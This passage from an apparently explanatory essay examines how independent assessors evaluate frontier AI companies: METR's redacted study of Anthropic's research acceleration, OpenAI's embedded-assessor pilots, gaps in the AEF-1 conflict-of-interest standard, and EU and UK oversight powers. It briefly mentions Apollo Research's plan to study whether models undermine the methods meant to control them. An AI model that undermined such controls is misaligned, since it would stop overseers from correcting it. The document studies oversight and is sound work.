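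Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR controlled the methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself. It worked from Anthropic's scores, training records and staff interviews.

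Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. Its main analysis of test scores gave a figure of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Someone who chose an analysis after seeing the results could therefore have reported almost no acceleration or a near tripling without inventing a number. METR published the range, which is the best safeguard against this after committing to one analysis in advance.

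It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would have preferred a high or a low number. Faster progress worries regulators but appeals to investors, and both Anthropic and OpenAI may soon sell shares to the public at very high valuations. When a commissioner has reasons to want either result, readers can't correct for its interest by adjusting the number in one direction.

The study also revealed a difference between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more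 informative. The public statement left out most of the doubt, though it was not false. An outsider with only the public report could not have found this difference, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that removing so much of the evidence had made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's commercial reason for the removal without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

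Anthropic kept Amodei's promise as worded, because it covered "key findings" and METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. The right to redact still gave Anthropic influence, because without the evidence readers can more easily dismiss a critical conclusion and must take a reassuring one on trust. METR's right to say when missing evidence mattered to a finding helps, since it lets readers see when a company has redacted too much. A further safeguard would be to let a second assessor, bound by the same confidentiality, read the redacted evidence and say whether it supports the conclusion.

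### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI named its own embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each would study some part of how the company aligns, tests and monitors its models. Alongside the announcement, OpenAI published protocols on scope, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication.

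Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the methods meant to keep those models or their successors under control. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for this in training, in tests and in the company's internal use of its models, and will ask whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo treats as essential. An assessor with this right can at least explain why it had to leave a question unanswered.

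Transluce has a smaller task. Its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI already used similar methodology reviews for gpt-oss, but Transluce will have better access than those reviewers did.

Many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four organisations but agrees that their access falls far short. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, and did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. The critics seem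 to be right about the shortfall, because Apollo itself describes its access as "scoped", and an employee would not need a separate agreement for each of four topics.

OpenAI may extend the access later, and a cautious start is defensible when outsiders have never worked this closely with unreleased models. But a pilot also puts assessors under strong pressure to secure repeat business, because they write their first reports knowing that the company will use the experience to decide whether to continue and with whom. OpenAI could have reduced this pressure by guaranteeing each organisation a second term regardless of its findings.

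### AEF-1 and its critic

The companies negotiated these terms one contract at a time, but the AI Evaluator Forum wants common minimum terms. Its standard AEF-1 gives the assessor control of the scope. That would be hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI chose the dates and the excluded topics. In its open letter on embedded evaluators, the Forum adds that companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent".

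AEF-1 bars some conflicts of interest outright, most importantly organisational or financial control of the assessor by the company that provides the system. For others it requires only disclosure, with a checklist of specific questions for the assessor. Bak-Coleman, whose doubts about the Forum's members were discussed earlier, reviewed the 19-page text on 3 December 2026 and found several gaps.

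One question on the checklist is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator who left the company last month, or who holds a job offer from it, could answer no, and the wording does allow this. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

During METR's study of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist correctly recorded that nobody was working for Anthropic at the same time. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own disclosures page, so METR evidently told readers more than the checklist question required. A general clause in AEF-1 also requires assessors to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which plainly covers job talks, but it relies on the assessor to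 think of them. A more careless organisation could fill in the whole checklist truthfully without mentioning such talks. The Forum could fix this by adding a time limit and the words "or discuss future work with" to the question.

Disclosing a conflict of interest also protects an assessment less than barring the conflicted evaluator. A reader who learns about the job talks can trust the study a little less but cannot tell what effect the talks had. METR could have taken the evaluator off the project. The test in its conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. This is a good test, but METR itself applies it.

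Another gap is that AEF-1 bars control by the company under assessment but does not expressly bar control by its rivals, although assessors must disclose a rival's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor the following year. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The investment could make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, or make OpenAI more reluctant to share secrets. American cardiologists have a stricter rule for the panels that write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker may discuss the affected recommendations but may not vote on them.

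AEF-1 does not cover shares that a sibling holds, and Bak-Coleman thinks it is generally too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. It also allows an assessor's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR refuses gifts made or directed by employees of frontier companies, but that rule would not cover a rich investor who never worked for one. Publishing donors' stakes would take little effort and would let readers judge for themselves.

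Better wording would not resolve Bak-Coleman's objection about future access. Every assessor who hopes to return has this conflict of interest, so disclosing it would not help readers judge any particular report.

The Forum's only defence so far is the standard itself, AEF-1. People involved in the project referred Bak-Coleman to it after his first post in November, and he replied in a second post. His criticism that AEF-1 hardly draws on the large literature about conflicts of interest also seems fair, since other professions settled many of these questions long ago.

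### Rules for auditors and powers to appoint them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes rules that would close some of the gaps in AEF-1. Its limits on auditors' other services would affect a firm like Accenture if the limits also covered large commercial partnerships. Its cooling-off period would have ruled out the job talks at METR, or at least any quick move afterwards.

They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The highest is continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots are much closer to the lowest level. The levels would make it harder for a company to present a short audit as continuous checking, but the company could still choose its auditor at any level.

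Few laws take the choice of evaluator away from companies. Under the Illinois statute the developer still hires the auditor, and the White House Accord is only a pledge. The European Union has gone furthest, because its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. In 2026 the Commission drafted rules on the access evaluators would have. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which welcomed the draft, the rules cover the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. This resembles the access Amodei and Altman promised, but the company could not withdraw it. However, the Commission has to decide to use the power in each case, so the Act does not place evaluators permanently inside a company.

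The table gives a rough judgement of which routes of influence each arrangement closes to the company.

| Arrangement | Choosing the assessor | Paying the assessor | Editing the report | Offering or refusing future work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's terms at Anthropic | Open | Closed by donations | Closed for conclusions, open for evidence | Open |
| AEF-1 | Open | Partly closed | Mostly closed | Open |
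| Bak-Coleman's wider disclosures | Open | Open but visible | Open | Job offers visible, access open |
| Brundage and colleagues' limits on services and job moves | Open | Partly closed | Open | Jobs mostly closed, access open |
| A common fund that also assigns assessors | Closed to any single company | Closed to any single company | Open | Mostly closed |
| Experts appointed by the European Commission | Closed | Closed | Mostly closed | Mostly closed |

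The common fund and the Commission's experts are the only arrangements that take the choice of assessor away from the company. The fund would still need the companies' consent to enter their offices, as would a public body unless the law gave it the power to enter. Britain's AI Security Institute hires and pays its own testers, so no company can choose them or threaten their salaries. But its access to unreleased models depends on the companies' cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September, days before Altman's pledge, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that by 25 September Anthropic had declined a second time, and that OpenAI was reportedly going to withhold new models as well. In the same month,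 both companies were promising to open their offices to evaluators they chose themselves.
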